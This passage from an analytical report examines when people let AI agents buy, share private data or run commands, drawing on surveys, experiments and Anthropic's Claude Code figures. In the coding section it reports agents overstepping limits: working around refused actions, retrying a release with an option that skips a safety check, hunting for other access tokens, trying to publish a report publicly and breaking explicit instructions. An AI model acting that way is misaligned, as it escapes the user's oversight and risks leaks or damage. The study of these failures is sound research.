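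Much of this overreach came from models acting without asking. People chose "confirm first" in half of their judgements, while the models asked in 4 percent of cases. A model could therefore score badly for buying things that the person would have approved if asked.

The models' instructions stated that the user had delegated the purchase, wanted it completed and did not want to be "pinged unless truly necessary", so a model that bought a suitable hoodie was doing roughly as told. In a separate test, the researchers varied the user's instruction in five steps. The models bought 34 percent of the base-card clothes under the most cautious version, which told them to buy only if confident and to ask if there was any doubt, and 97 percent under the most permissive, which told them to "just buy the best match". The cautious figure is close to the 41 percent of base-card judgements in which people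 allowed automatic purchase, but the models may not have held back in the same cases.

The models differed from people more clearly in which facts made them stop:

- **Returnability.** Under the most permissive instruction, the models bought 83 percent of the final-sale clothes and 90 percent of the non-refundable rooms. Nearly all the annotators had wanted to confirm such purchases.
- **Taste.** The models bought 89 percent of the items described as a poor match for the shopper, against 29 percent of the human judgements.
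- **Evidence.** They were more careful when the product information failed to settle the shopper's concern. Even so, when they did buy on weak evidence, the same model had itself labelled the evidence missing or conflicting 60 percent of the time.
- **Price.** Under the more permissive instructions, the models bought at nearly the same rate whether an item cost 12 percent of the shopper's limit or 90 percent. When the price rose to 120 percent of the limit, purchases fell to almost zero, even among the least restrained models.

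Shimizu and colleagues also tried a separate, cheaper model as a checkpoint. Before each purchase, it checked whether the product information resolved the shopper's concern, and if not, it sent the user a question instead. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it sent the user 181 questions, compared with 657 under a policy of always asking. However, the model checked only product evidence, so it would have let through the base-card purchases that people wanted to confirm, because the evidence on those cards was already complete.

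### What shoppers say in surveys

Shimizu and colleagues compare their result with a survey of 25,590 consumers, in which 74 percent said they would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would allow autonomous purchases. They cite the survey through a news article. The original report is *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), from Accenture, a consultancy that advises companies on selling through AI agents. Accenture ran the survey online in 16 countries in January 2026.

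In the original, the 74 percent are people who would tell an agent to "perform specific tasks". Accenture's examples include reordering a product, renewing a subscription, negotiating a deal and settling a complaint. One sample request is "Organize a return for my shoes." Some of these tasks involve payment and others do not, so the figure says little about spending. (The report also leads with a different 74 percent, the share who would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them.)

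Thirty-two percent would let an agent choose what to buy within a budget and stated preferences. In Accenture's description, the customer still checks the choice before approving payment, so this is another ask-first arrangement. Only 9 percent would let an agent start and complete purchases by itself, and even then within set boundaries, such as $200 a week for groceries. Among the steps of a purchase that Accenture examined, payment was the biggest obstacle, with 12 percent open to an agent handling that decision alone. Shimizu and colleagues' "about one in ten" fits either number.

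The survey and the experiment gave different results for hotels. Among Accenture's five groups of purchases, travel had the lowest acceptance of autonomous buying, at 7.0 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for the group that includes fashion and 12.5 percent for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts. A participant from Hong Kong was happy for an agent to handle plane tickets but wanted to choose the hotel room personally, because the view and the feel of the room mattered. The ZOZO annotators saw cards that each named and described a hotel, so they were judging whether to book a known room, which is easier to delegate than the search for one.

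More people accept purchases by an agent when the survey question includes a concrete limit. The marketing firm RTB House surveyed more than 1,800 people in four countries. According to Retail Dive, 42 percent of the American millennials surveyed would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the purchases within seven days, and about a third would without the return option. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 23 percent of adults trust generative AI to handle transactions for them, though 54 percent have used AI for at least one shopping task.

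| What people would accept | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent carries out specific tasks on instruction | Consumers in 16 countries (Accenture) | 74% |
| An agent chooses, and the customer approves payment | Same | 32% |
| An agent buys by itself within set boundaries | Same | 9% |
| An agent buys within $250, with returns for seven days | US millennials (RTB House) | 42% |
| An agent buys within $250, without that safeguard | Same | About a third |

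The gap between 9 percent and a third is large, given that both questions describe an agent buying within limits. Differences in age and country probably explain some of it. The RTB House question also names an amount many people could afford to lose, while Accenture's category covers any autonomous purchasing. Both sponsors do business in online commerce, so neither is a neutral source on how ready consumers are.

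Other research firms agree that most people stop short of letting an agent pay. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that some consumers are comfortable with an agent filling a shopping cart, but the vast majority of them do not want it to pay. The few exceptions are mostly routine purchases, cheap items or transactions under strict preset rules. Gartner (2026) likewise advises retailers to build tools for research and price comparison rather than fully autonomous shopping agents.

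Shoppers also have practical reasons to check. In Gartner's survey of 846 US consumers in late 2025, 54 percent of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy. Wahba describes a test in which Visa told 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, and only 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

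### Approving an amount in advance

A spending limit is partial approval, since the user agrees to an amount and leaves other decisions to the agent. To enforce the limit, the payment system needs a payment mandate, a record of what the user has agreed to pay for. The system then rejects any payment outside the mandate, regardless of the model's output.

Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, uses very narrow mandates. According to Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent submits a "spend request" for a specific amount at a specific seller, the customer approves it, and Link returns a single-use payment credential. The agent never sees the customer's real card number. Meta's Muse uses this system, and Stripe promises that customers will approve the total of every Muse purchase in the chat.

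Such a credential controls how much an agent spends and where better than it controls what the agent buys. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* gives the amount, currency and merchant as examples of what it can restrict. None of these limits would stop an agent from buying the wrong size of shoe from the right shop at the right price, so the customer has to notice the mistake in the chat before approving the purchase.

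Customers delegate more when they approve a budget instead of each purchase. When Stripe introduced the wallet for agents, customers had to review each request, but the company planned to add spending limits and let people choose when an agent could act without further approval. Link's developer page, *Give your agent a wallet you control*, lets customers either approve each amount or "approve a budget and let your agent handle the rest". Wahba describes OpenAI's Wallet as paying within limits that the customer sets, whereas OpenAI promises that the user will approve each purchase. Such a limit may cap what the agent can propose, with each purchase still needing approval.

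The ZOZO study suggests that a budget alone would not satisfy many people. The researchers describe the shopper's stated limit as an auto-purchase ceiling. The base cards priced every item at 60 percent of that limit, but the annotators still withheld automatic purchase in most of their judgements. For the models, the limit was nearly the only thing about price that affected the judgement. An agent with a $100 limit for shoes could therefore spend $90 on a final-sale pair without asking, while most of the annotators would have wanted a prompt.

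Spending limits might work better if they also required that the item be returnable. The annotators agreed more about final sales than about anything else, and the RTB House respondents became more willing to delegate when they could return items. A rule such as "buy without asking if it costs under $50 and I can return it" would fit both results. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it would depend on the agent reading the return policy correctly.

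### What agents have bought so far

The use of shopping agents has grown quickly in 2026 from almost nothing. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that about 70 agents used Link, a wallet with 300 million users, in September and about 200 by mid-October, though agents remained a small part of its business.

The first big test was the long weekend from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, when Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend in 2025. If the total was similar this year, agents accounted for about one dollar in every 2,000. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping "a three-month-old technology" and said people who tried it seemed to be coming back.

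Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agent orders at the shops the company protects against fraud reached 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Forter doesn't publish the number of orders, and growth from a tiny base can produce a very large multiple, so this figure is compatible with Stripe's modest total.

Surveys suggest far wider use. FashionUnited's *7 in 10 US consumers use AI to shop* cites a poll of 2,000 US adults by the marketing agency LDWW, in which 30 percent said they had used AI to complete a purchase. Many of them may have asked a chatbot for advice and then paid for the item themselves. Forter's data is a better guide to delegated buying because it counts only orders that the agent placed.

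Those agent orders averaged $218 over the season, compared with $98 when people bought directly. Only 26 percent of agent orders cost less than $50, and 28 percent cost more than $200. This is surprising, because Forrester found that people begin by delegating cheap and routine purchases, and nearly a third of Accenture's respondents said that starting this way would make them more comfortable. Early users may be wealthier or more enthusiastic than the average shopper, and an agent may not seem worth the trouble for a small purchase. Travel orders, which averaged $509, also raised the overall average.

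But a person may have approved a large order that an agent placed. Muse, which asks users to approve each purchase, accounted for 53 percent of the agent orders on Forter's network in the week to November 29. Users had therefore approved about half of these orders, and possibly many more. The totals exclude refused purchases, so they don't measure how often shoppers said no.

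## Access to private information

An agent needs information about its user to pay a bill or book a hospital visit, but it may ask for more than the task requires. In Yan's experiment, about a third of the people who answered every prompt let the assistant read bank transactions that no task required. Yan's script had only two such requests. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied many more, with 203 participants, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Participants often withheld data that sounded sensitive even when the task needed it, and often shared unnecessary data that seemed harmless.

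### Training an assistant in the year 2049

The researchers recruited 205 US adults through the online recruitment service Prolific and removed two for invalid responses. On a website, they asked participants to imagine living in 2049 and to train a personal assistant called MIRA, which would later manage permissions for them. Each participant went through 20 tasks from eight areas of life. For each task, MIRA listed the data it requested and the app that would receive it.

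*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reprints two of the tasks. In one, the user wants to schedule a $1,200 rent payment, and MIRA asks to give the banking app a payment note and the user's account number, email and password. In the other, the user wants a weekend in San Francisco with some surfing, and MIRA asks, among other things, to pass the content of the user's emails to a local search tool.

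For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could say yes or no once and have MIRA ask again in future. In five of the 20 tasks, the researchers included data that the task did not need. Every task came with a warning that MIRA or the apps might collect incorrect or unnecessary data.

### Lasting permission by area of life

| Area | Always share | Never share | Ask again next time |
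|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 56% | 3% | 42% |
| Health and fitness | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| Smart home | 42% | 9% | 49% |
| Travel | 36% | 11% | 54% |
| Shopping | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| Work and productivity | 31% | 9% | 61% |
| Social life | 30% | 8% | 62% |
| Finance | 22% | 17% | 61% |

The last column combines one-time approvals and one-time refusals, and rounding makes some rows add up to 101.

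People mostly agreed to share their financial data, although the bottom row might suggest otherwise. Counting one-time approvals, they approved 75 percent of the banking app's requests and 73 percent of the tax app's, compared with 92 percent for a film database. The bigger difference was in how long the permission lasted. People chose "always" for the film database more than twice as often as for the banking app. As with purchases, many people were willing to say yes but wanted to be asked each time.

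Health apps ranked second for lasting permission. Participants approved at least 83 percent of each health app's requests, and medical test results were among the ten kinds of data they disagreed about least. The apps included a hospital booking service and a fitness tracker, which have an obvious use for such information.

Preferences also varied within an area. For travel, people chose "always" for the calendar in 44 percent of cases but for cloud storage in only 18 percent. Wu and colleagues found that the travel tasks always used cloud storage to fetch documents such as passport scans and visa records.

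People's stated privacy concerns did not consistently predict their choices. Those who named travel as a top privacy concern answered "always" to 20 percent of travel requests, compared with 36 percent for all participants. Those who named finance answered "always" to 22 percent of financial requests, the same as everyone else. Flemings and Annavaram had language models predict individual participants' answers in this study and four others. The models' predictions were often worse when based only on a person's stated attitudes to privacy than when based only on that person's experience with AI.

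### Sensitive data and needed data

Participants withheld a child's name in 65 percent of requests, information about their work in 57 percent and passport information in 54 percent. They withheld Social Security numbers, which Americans use for taxes and benefits, in about 46 percent of cases, although tasks often require them. They over-shared the name of their workspace on Slack, an office chat service, in 89 percent of cases.

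These examples suggest that people react to how sensitive the data sounds rather than to whether the task needs it. But they are striking cases from a list of 75 general kinds of data, so they aren't enough to establish this. Another part of the study tests it better. For some tasks, participants picked out the data they thought MIRA would need, so Wu and colleagues could compare those beliefs with what the task required.

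| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared, always or once | Answered "never share" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% | 6% |
| Yes | No | 67% | 18% |
| No | Yes | 78% | 10% |
| No | No | 38% | 41% |

People shared unneeded data about twice as often when they wrongly thought it was necessary. Wu and colleagues take the 78 percent as a sign that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong. But participants had picked out the data themselves, so they may instead have misunderstood the task.

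Beliefs about need cannot fully explain what people shared. When people thought data was unnecessary, they still shared it 67 percent of the time if the task did need it and 38 percent if it did not. Something else about the data must have made them more careful with the unneeded items. Sensitivity is a plausible explanation, since a request to send someone's emails to a search tool looks alarming whatever the task. The study did not vary sensitivity and need separately, so this is an inference.

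The sensitivity of data might prompt caution more reliably than whether the task needs it, because sensitivity is easier to judge. Anyone can tell that a passport number is sensitive, but a person has to know how a booking works to tell whether it requires one.

People do consider whether information is needed when they explain their choices. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) recorded students' thoughts as they worked with a chatbot. Eight students tended to disclose sensitive information when they believed the chatbot had to consider it, while the sensitivity of the information influenced four. Some wouldn't anonymize their data if it meant even a slight loss of accuracy. This reasoning protects people only if they judge the need correctly, and Wu's participants often misjudged it.

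Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) confirm in *CIDER* that people respond strongly to what a disclosure would reveal. They collected 14,850 yes-or-no judgements from 169 people about sharing private information, and told some participants that the sender was using an AI assistant. All the scenarios broke an ordinary expectation of privacy, as when a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. For each scenario, participants judged nine wordings, from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully identifiable.

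Acceptance fell from 74 percent for the vaguest anonymous wording to 29 percent for the most detailed wording that identified the person. Identifying the person in the vague version cut acceptance to 37 percent, whereas adding full detail without identifying anyone cut it only to 56 percent. This may help explain why Wu's participants guarded a child's name so closely. It also suggests that a yes-or-no question about sharing leaves out the option of sharing a vaguer version, which many people would accept.

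### Who decides what a task needs

Whether a participant over-shared or under-shared depends on what data each task needs, which Wu and colleagues decided themselves. They defined 21 tools, listed the data each one required and treated that list as the correct answer. By that standard, no participant answered every request appropriately, and only 19 percent did so for at least 90 percent of the data.

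Some of the participants' supposed mistakes look like good judgement. Account passwords are among the data they under-shared, but refusing to give an assistant a bank password is ordinary caution, and a payment system could let the user log in directly instead. The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with children's names and travel details, which an app could sometimes replace with dummy values. For example, a parent can get a bedtime story without revealing the child's real name.

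The measure also doesn't account for how long permission lasts. Someone who gives a tax app their Social Security number once and someone who gives the app permanent access to the number both count as having answered appropriately, though the risks are quite different.

Wu and colleagues argue that people withheld sensitive data deliberately, because those who did so often named the relevant area as a concern. Of the roughly 68 people who withheld a Social Security number, 25 (37 percent) had named finance. That is about what chance would produce, since each participant named three of eight areas, and a random choice of three would include finance 37.5 percent of the time. The figure for account passwords was higher, at 15 of 30 people, but that group is small.

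The evidence of over-sharing is stronger. A local search tool has no obvious need for someone's emails, and even when participants correctly judged that a task didn't need certain data, they shared it more than a third of the time. Still, the count treats all unneeded data alike, although giving a password to a dishonest app could do far more harm than revealing the name of a Slack workspace, which will rarely hurt anyone.

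### When the agent asks for too much

The five tasks with unneeded data also show that people are less willing to share when an agent makes visible mistakes. The share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17 percent on tasks without mistakes to 26 percent on tasks with them. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68 to 79 percent.

Wu and colleagues conclude that mistakes make users less willing to grant permission. The rise in "never" answers is fairly convincing evidence. The comparison appears to be between the five tasks with mistakes and the 15 without. If so, more people chose "never" on the faulty tasks even though they had far fewer chances to do so. Many had evidently noticed that something was wrong with the request.

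The fall in "always" answers is weaker evidence, because fewer chances to choose "always" could cause it even if attitudes didn't change. Participants who granted lasting permission on the faulty tasks granted about as much as before. The comparison also doesn't show whether people became stricter about the agent's later, legitimate requests, as they would if they had lost trust in it. To test this, researchers would have to show mistakes to only one of two groups, then give both the same tasks.

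### How consistent people were

Many participants allowed every request or refused every request within a single area of life. About 85 percent did so for entertainment and smart-home requests, about half for work, health and social life, and between 32 and 44 percent for shopping, finance and travel. Wu and colleagues used this pattern to build a program that predicts people's answers.

Some of the consistency in people's answers comes from how often they said yes. Someone who approves nine in ten requests at random would still treat two requests alike 82 percent of the time. Uniform answers about films and music may therefore show little more than that a person sees no reason to object.

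Inconsistent answers can also be a sign of care. The ten participants whose answers varied most within an area all rated privacy as very important, and eight had low to moderate trust in AI. In finance, they often refused to share Social Security numbers, account numbers and login details but allowed their tax filing status, savings goals and payment notes to be shared. A single rule for all financial data would have either blocked information they were willing to share or released information they wanted to keep private.

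*CIDER* gives more reason to doubt that a preference carries over from one situation to another. Guo and colleagues compared each person's answers to the nine wordings across pairs of situations and found that, on average, the answers differed for 36 percent of the wordings. Given the study's overall approval rates, answers drawn at random from all participants would have differed for about 46 percent, so knowing a person's choices in one situation helps predict their choices in another, but only moderately. The two studies are compatible, since the *CIDER* situations ranged widely and Wu's participants also varied more across areas than within them. Only 9 percent of Wu's participants kept the same preferences in every area they saw.

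### The effect of mentioning privacy

Before showing any tasks, Wu and colleagues asked participants how important privacy was to them and what worried them about AI tools, hoping to get the careful answers people might give when setting up a real assistant. An earlier survey experiment, *Now that you mention it*, suggests that such questions can affect people's answers. Its participants became more cautious about disclosing sensitive and identifying information after reading about companies' privacy practices, even when what they read was positive.

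The questions and repeated warnings probably made Wu's participants more guarded than ordinary users, so everyday over-sharing could be worse than the study found. But participants could also have shared more because nobody's real passport or bank account was at risk, and because the website promised that a trained MIRA would spare them from deciding each case.

People seem to overlook many privacy leaks in an AI agent's messages when nobody mentions privacy. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to a friend or a post about a trip, and then compare it with an agent's version. The researchers had chosen agent messages that leaked sensitive information, but did not mention privacy until participants had chosen. Forty-eight percent preferred the agent's message or thought both were good. Harmful disclosure,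 as participants themselves later rated it, rose from 15.7 percent in their drafts to between 38 and 55 percent in the messages they accepted, depending on how one counts those who liked both. Only 28 percent chose their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy as a reason.

The format may matter as much as the lack of a reminder. MIRA listed each piece of data separately, so a participant was unlikely to miss the words "account password". In a finished message, the same information can appear in the middle of a friendly paragraph, where it is easier to miss.

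People can fail to notice when an agent reveals information they have just marked as private. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 people supplied real personal information and marked what the others in a simulated group chat should not know. For a third of them, an agent with access to all of this information then spoke on their behalf and revealed at least one sensitive item. Only 63 percent of these participants recognized the disclosure. The figure was 62 percent among those who had to approve every message before the agent sent it, and 68 percent among those whom the agent consulted only when it detected a risk. With about 50 people in each group, that is a difference of three people.

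## Commands and file changes by coding agents

Participants in the studies of purchases and private data answered questions about imaginary shoppers and assistants. Programmers who use a coding agent make decisions that affect their own work, because the agent edits their files and runs commands on their computers. According to figures published by Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, refuse very few single actions but reject more than a third of the plans it shows them.

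### Few refused prompts, many rejected plans

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, reports that users refused about 7 percent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August users refused 3 percent of the prompts but rejected 39 percent of plans.

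In plan mode, Claude Code reads files and runs commands to explore the program, but it does not edit the source code. It then shows a written plan for carrying out the task, and the user can approve it or keep planning. A user who approves the plan also chooses whether to let the edits go ahead or review each one.

A permission prompt usually concerns one step in work whose direction the user has already accepted. A plan sets that direction, while changing it still takes almost no effort. It also contains many decisions, and one bad decision is enough for a user to reject the whole plan. If a user objects to 3 percent of steps, independently, the chance of at least one objection in a plan of n steps is 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39 percent at 16 steps. Real plans are not sets of independent steps, and Anthropic does not report how long they are. But the same person, applying the same standards,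 could easily refuse 3 percent of prompts and 39 percent of plans.

Anthropic instead takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That may well be true, particularly of people who chose plan mode to review the approach. But Anthropic doesn't say what counts as a rejected plan, and many users who rejected one may only have wanted changes.

Independent data also show people intervening when an agent presents its plan. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Presenting a finished plan made up 0.1 percent of the agents' tool calls, yet it was the last call in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted. (A turn is everything an agent does in response to one message.) The agent waits for an answer after presenting a plan, so interrupting it then amounts to rejecting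 the plan.

The fall in the share of prompts refused, from 7 to 3 percent, is harder to interpret. Anthropic doesn't give the sample or the period for either figure. The agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, users may have become less careful, or the mix of actions that triggered prompts may have changed. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex, and its test with a planted dangerous command supports that suspicion.

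But we would also expect a low refusal rate if nearly all the prompts concerned necessary work. Yan's participants who answered every prompt refused only about 6 percent of required actions, which is close to the overall refusal rate for Claude Code.

### Turning the prompts off

The refusal rate covers only the prompts that users still see, and many users have removed some or all of them. One way is an allow-rule, a standing rule that lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. Anthropic reports these figures, with the ones for allow-rules dating from June 2026:

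| How users removed prompts | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote at least one allow-rule for commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed every command | 5% |
| Allowed any program in a language such as Python | Another 43% |
| Turned off permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, at least once | 62% of users |
| Started with permission checks turned off | 25% of interactive sessions |

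A rule that lets an agent run any program in a language such as Python lets it do nearly anything, because those programs can delete files, change settings or send data over the internet. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid approving the same test fifty times may not have meant to allow all of that.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5 and 43 percent are shares of all users or only of those who wrote an allow-rule. Almost everyone with an allow-rule has one that permits practically anything if the figures cover all users, but only about half of them do, or roughly a quarter of all users, if the figures cover just the rule-writers. The 62 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because one click on "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts as much as months without any checks.

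These choices can raise the refusal rate by removing easy approvals from the record, or lower it if users have allowed commands that they would sometimes have refused.

Users who turn off permission prompts can still forbid particular actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that forbid an action still apply when the user has bypassed permission checks. Some practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly gave blanket approval but kept certain tools, commands, passwords or sensitive code off limits. A log of answered prompts would leave out these advance refusals and make these people look entirely permissive.

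Future figures will be even harder to compare. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which an AI model checks risky actions in place of the user. Users with a different default keep it, although Anthropic asks many of them once whether to switch. In auto mode, the agent goes back to asking the user after the checker has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users who see prompts only at that point will be judging much more troublesome actions than the users behind the 3 percent figure did.

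### Approving in advance and interrupting later

Experienced users let Claude Code run without manual approval more often than newer users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among users with around 750 sessions. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in around 9 percent.

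Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This makes sense, because a person who no longer sees approval prompts has to object in some other way.

Practitioners also say they combine several ways of overseeing agents. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69 percent said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52 percent check the result at the end, and 51 percent set limits beforehand. But 40 percent also let the agent run with little active monitoring, which one interviewee described as "just hope it does the right thing."

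The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of protection than it appears, because many interruptions had other purposes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the most common category, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful command, but the categories do not show how many. Interruptions also come after the agent has started, which is too late to stop a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

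The pattern also does not prove that experience changes people's behavior. The data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed newcomers towards approving each action. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the same figures more cautiously, writing in a heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

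In the SWE-chat data, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent. If people were replacing approvals with interruptions, as in Anthropic's explanation, we might expect the rate to rise. The stable rate is only weak evidence against that explanation, because Baumann and colleagues did not track how individual users changed, and the number of projects in the data more than tripled after the first release in April.

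Most objections come after the agent has finished its turn. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in about 46 percent of their messages by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. This figure is rough because a language model labelled the messages, and it matched human judgements of whether a message was an objection only 79 percent of the time. It is still far higher than the 3 percent of prompts that Claude Code users refuse.

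Many of these later complaints are about agents exceeding their authority rather than writing faulty code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 16,118 episodes in which a programmer objected to something an agent had done. In 38 percent, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 10 percent it had gone beyond the request, for instance by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. An episode could fall into both groups. Programmers were most likely to take over the work themselves when an agent had gone beyond the request, perhaps because undoing the extra changes was easier than explaining to the agent what to undo.

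So experienced users still supervise their agents, but the data don't show whether they prevent as many unwanted actions as they would by reading every prompt.

### What practitioners say they would refuse

Anthropic's figures do not separate deletions from harmless commands. The best evidence on that difference is *Let the Agent Do It?*, which interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. The 107 survey respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission, or were not sure whether they had, answered the questions about permissions.

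| Response | Kind of request or circumstance | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98% |
| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| | Clearly limited access | 81% |
| | A tool or vendor they trust | 57% |
| | Safeguards against risky actions | 55% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69% |
| | A request that does not fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 62% |
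| | Email or other personal information | 59% |
| | Root access (full control of the computer) | 56% |
| | Deletion | 23% |

Respondents compared each kind of request with others, so these figures are not refusal rates. The 98 percent means that nearly everyone finds reading easier to accept than other requests, not that they approve 98 percent of requests to read. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and about half worked in Sweden or Brazil. The answer options came from the interviews, so respondents could tick worries that might not have occurred to them otherwise.

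Two of the most popular answers can conflict, because opening a file full of passwords is read-only access but also exposes sensitive data. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens, which work like passwords. The search changed nothing, but it could have given the agent access intended for a different task. Practitioners who say they are comfortable with agents reading files are probably thinking of the program's source code.

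People also seem more willing to say "never" in a survey, where the answer has no consequences for them, than in a rule that takes effect. Only 3 percent of Yan's rule-writers banned deletion, compared with 23 percent of these practitioners, and 29 percent banned access to private information, compared with around 60 percent. Professionals may also have worse deletions in mind than Yan's participants, who worked outside the software industry.

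### Reasons for allowing or refusing

Several practitioners said in interviews that they preferred to limit the agent to one file, folder or working directory. One had given an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change a single project, but the agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

Practitioners also considered whether an action fit the task. One said they would probably decline a request that seemed unrelated to what they had asked for. Another wanted to know the reason for a deletion: "why do you want to delete this?" Yan's participants judged payments similarly.

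In the survey, 64 percent of respondents said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 77 percent said the same about requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Reviewers may still approve a request after checking it, because an unfamiliar command can turn out to be an ordinary part of the work, particularly when the reviewer is new to the tool.

The practitioner who questioned deletions relied on backups to limit the harm from mistakes, and on Git, a version-control system that stores earlier states of a project so that programmers can restore them. Even so, this person described an agent that had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive while working in a confined environment. If a deletion was justified, they preferred to do it themselves. Another interviewee felt the same about installing drivers and changing system settings, so both refuse to let the agent take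 some actions even when they agree that the actions are needed.

Where the agent runs matters for similar reasons. Some practitioners gave it more freedom inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and systems a program can reach. Some were also stricter at work than on personal projects, as were 31 percent of the survey respondents.

People may trust an agent because of their experience with it, its vendor's reputation or the safeguards around it. They can trust it without believing everything it reports, and 63 percent of the 115 respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. A run of approvals does not necessarily show that trust has grown, since people also approve out of fatigue or haste.

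### Refusing an action or refusing the whole approach

One interviewee was debugging a program with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and refused several of its requests. Eventually the agent stopped asking but kept working. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," the interviewee said. They could not tell whether the new method stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

A plain "no" can mean that this particular action is unacceptable or that the agent should give up the whole approach, and the agent can't tell which. *Let the Agent Do It?* gives the example of a password file. A user might forbid the agent to read that file, or forbid anything that requires the password. Finding another way to finish the task is helpful if the user objected only to reading the file, but it defies a user who objected to any use of the password.

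When the checker in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method without trying to get around the restriction. In another example from Anthropic's log, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried the same approach again with an option that skipped the check. An alternative can also be worse than the original. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it.

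Users can try to rule out an approach in advance, but the available rules mostly deal with specific commands, files and websites. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined 481 public instruction files that programmers had written for Claude Code. The agent reads these files as text, so the effect of a prohibition depends on how the model interprets it. Yan found 870 security-related instructions in the files. Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce between about 4 and 16 percent of them without extra programming, depending on how closely the control had to fit the instruction.

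One instruction, "Do not run rails credentials", had a matching control because it names a command that software can block. "Never commit secrets or tokens" had none, because the controls can recognize the command that saves work to the project's history but can't check that work for secrets. Yan did not count the custom checks that programmers can write for such cases. The instruction files came from a limited set of search results, and the keyword search missed about a third of the security rules, so the percentages may differ elsewhere. Still, the examples show that a whole approach is hard to forbid, since a password can leak through many different commands and no list covers them all.

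A broad ban can block harmless commands along with harmful ones. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code checks bans before allow-rules, so an allow-rule cannot make an exception to a ban. A user who blocks every command for Amazon's cloud service also blocks the harmless one that lists stored files. The broad categories in Yan's experiment on standing rules caused the same problem.

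Rejecting a plan is a more practical way to refuse an approach, because the user sees the intended method before any code changes and can explain what to do instead. This may be another reason people reject plans so much more often than single actions.

Refusals are hard to count when an agent tries another way after being refused. Five refused prompts may be five separate objections, or one objection to an approach that the agent keeps trying in slightly different forms. If the agent finds a method that needs no permission, the log may show one refusal followed by a completed task, even though the user never accepted the result.

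### Why "deletion" is too broad a category

Sixty-nine percent of practitioners were less willing to allow deletion, but only 23 percent ruled it out. Some may be more cautious by nature than others, but they may also have had very different deletions in mind.

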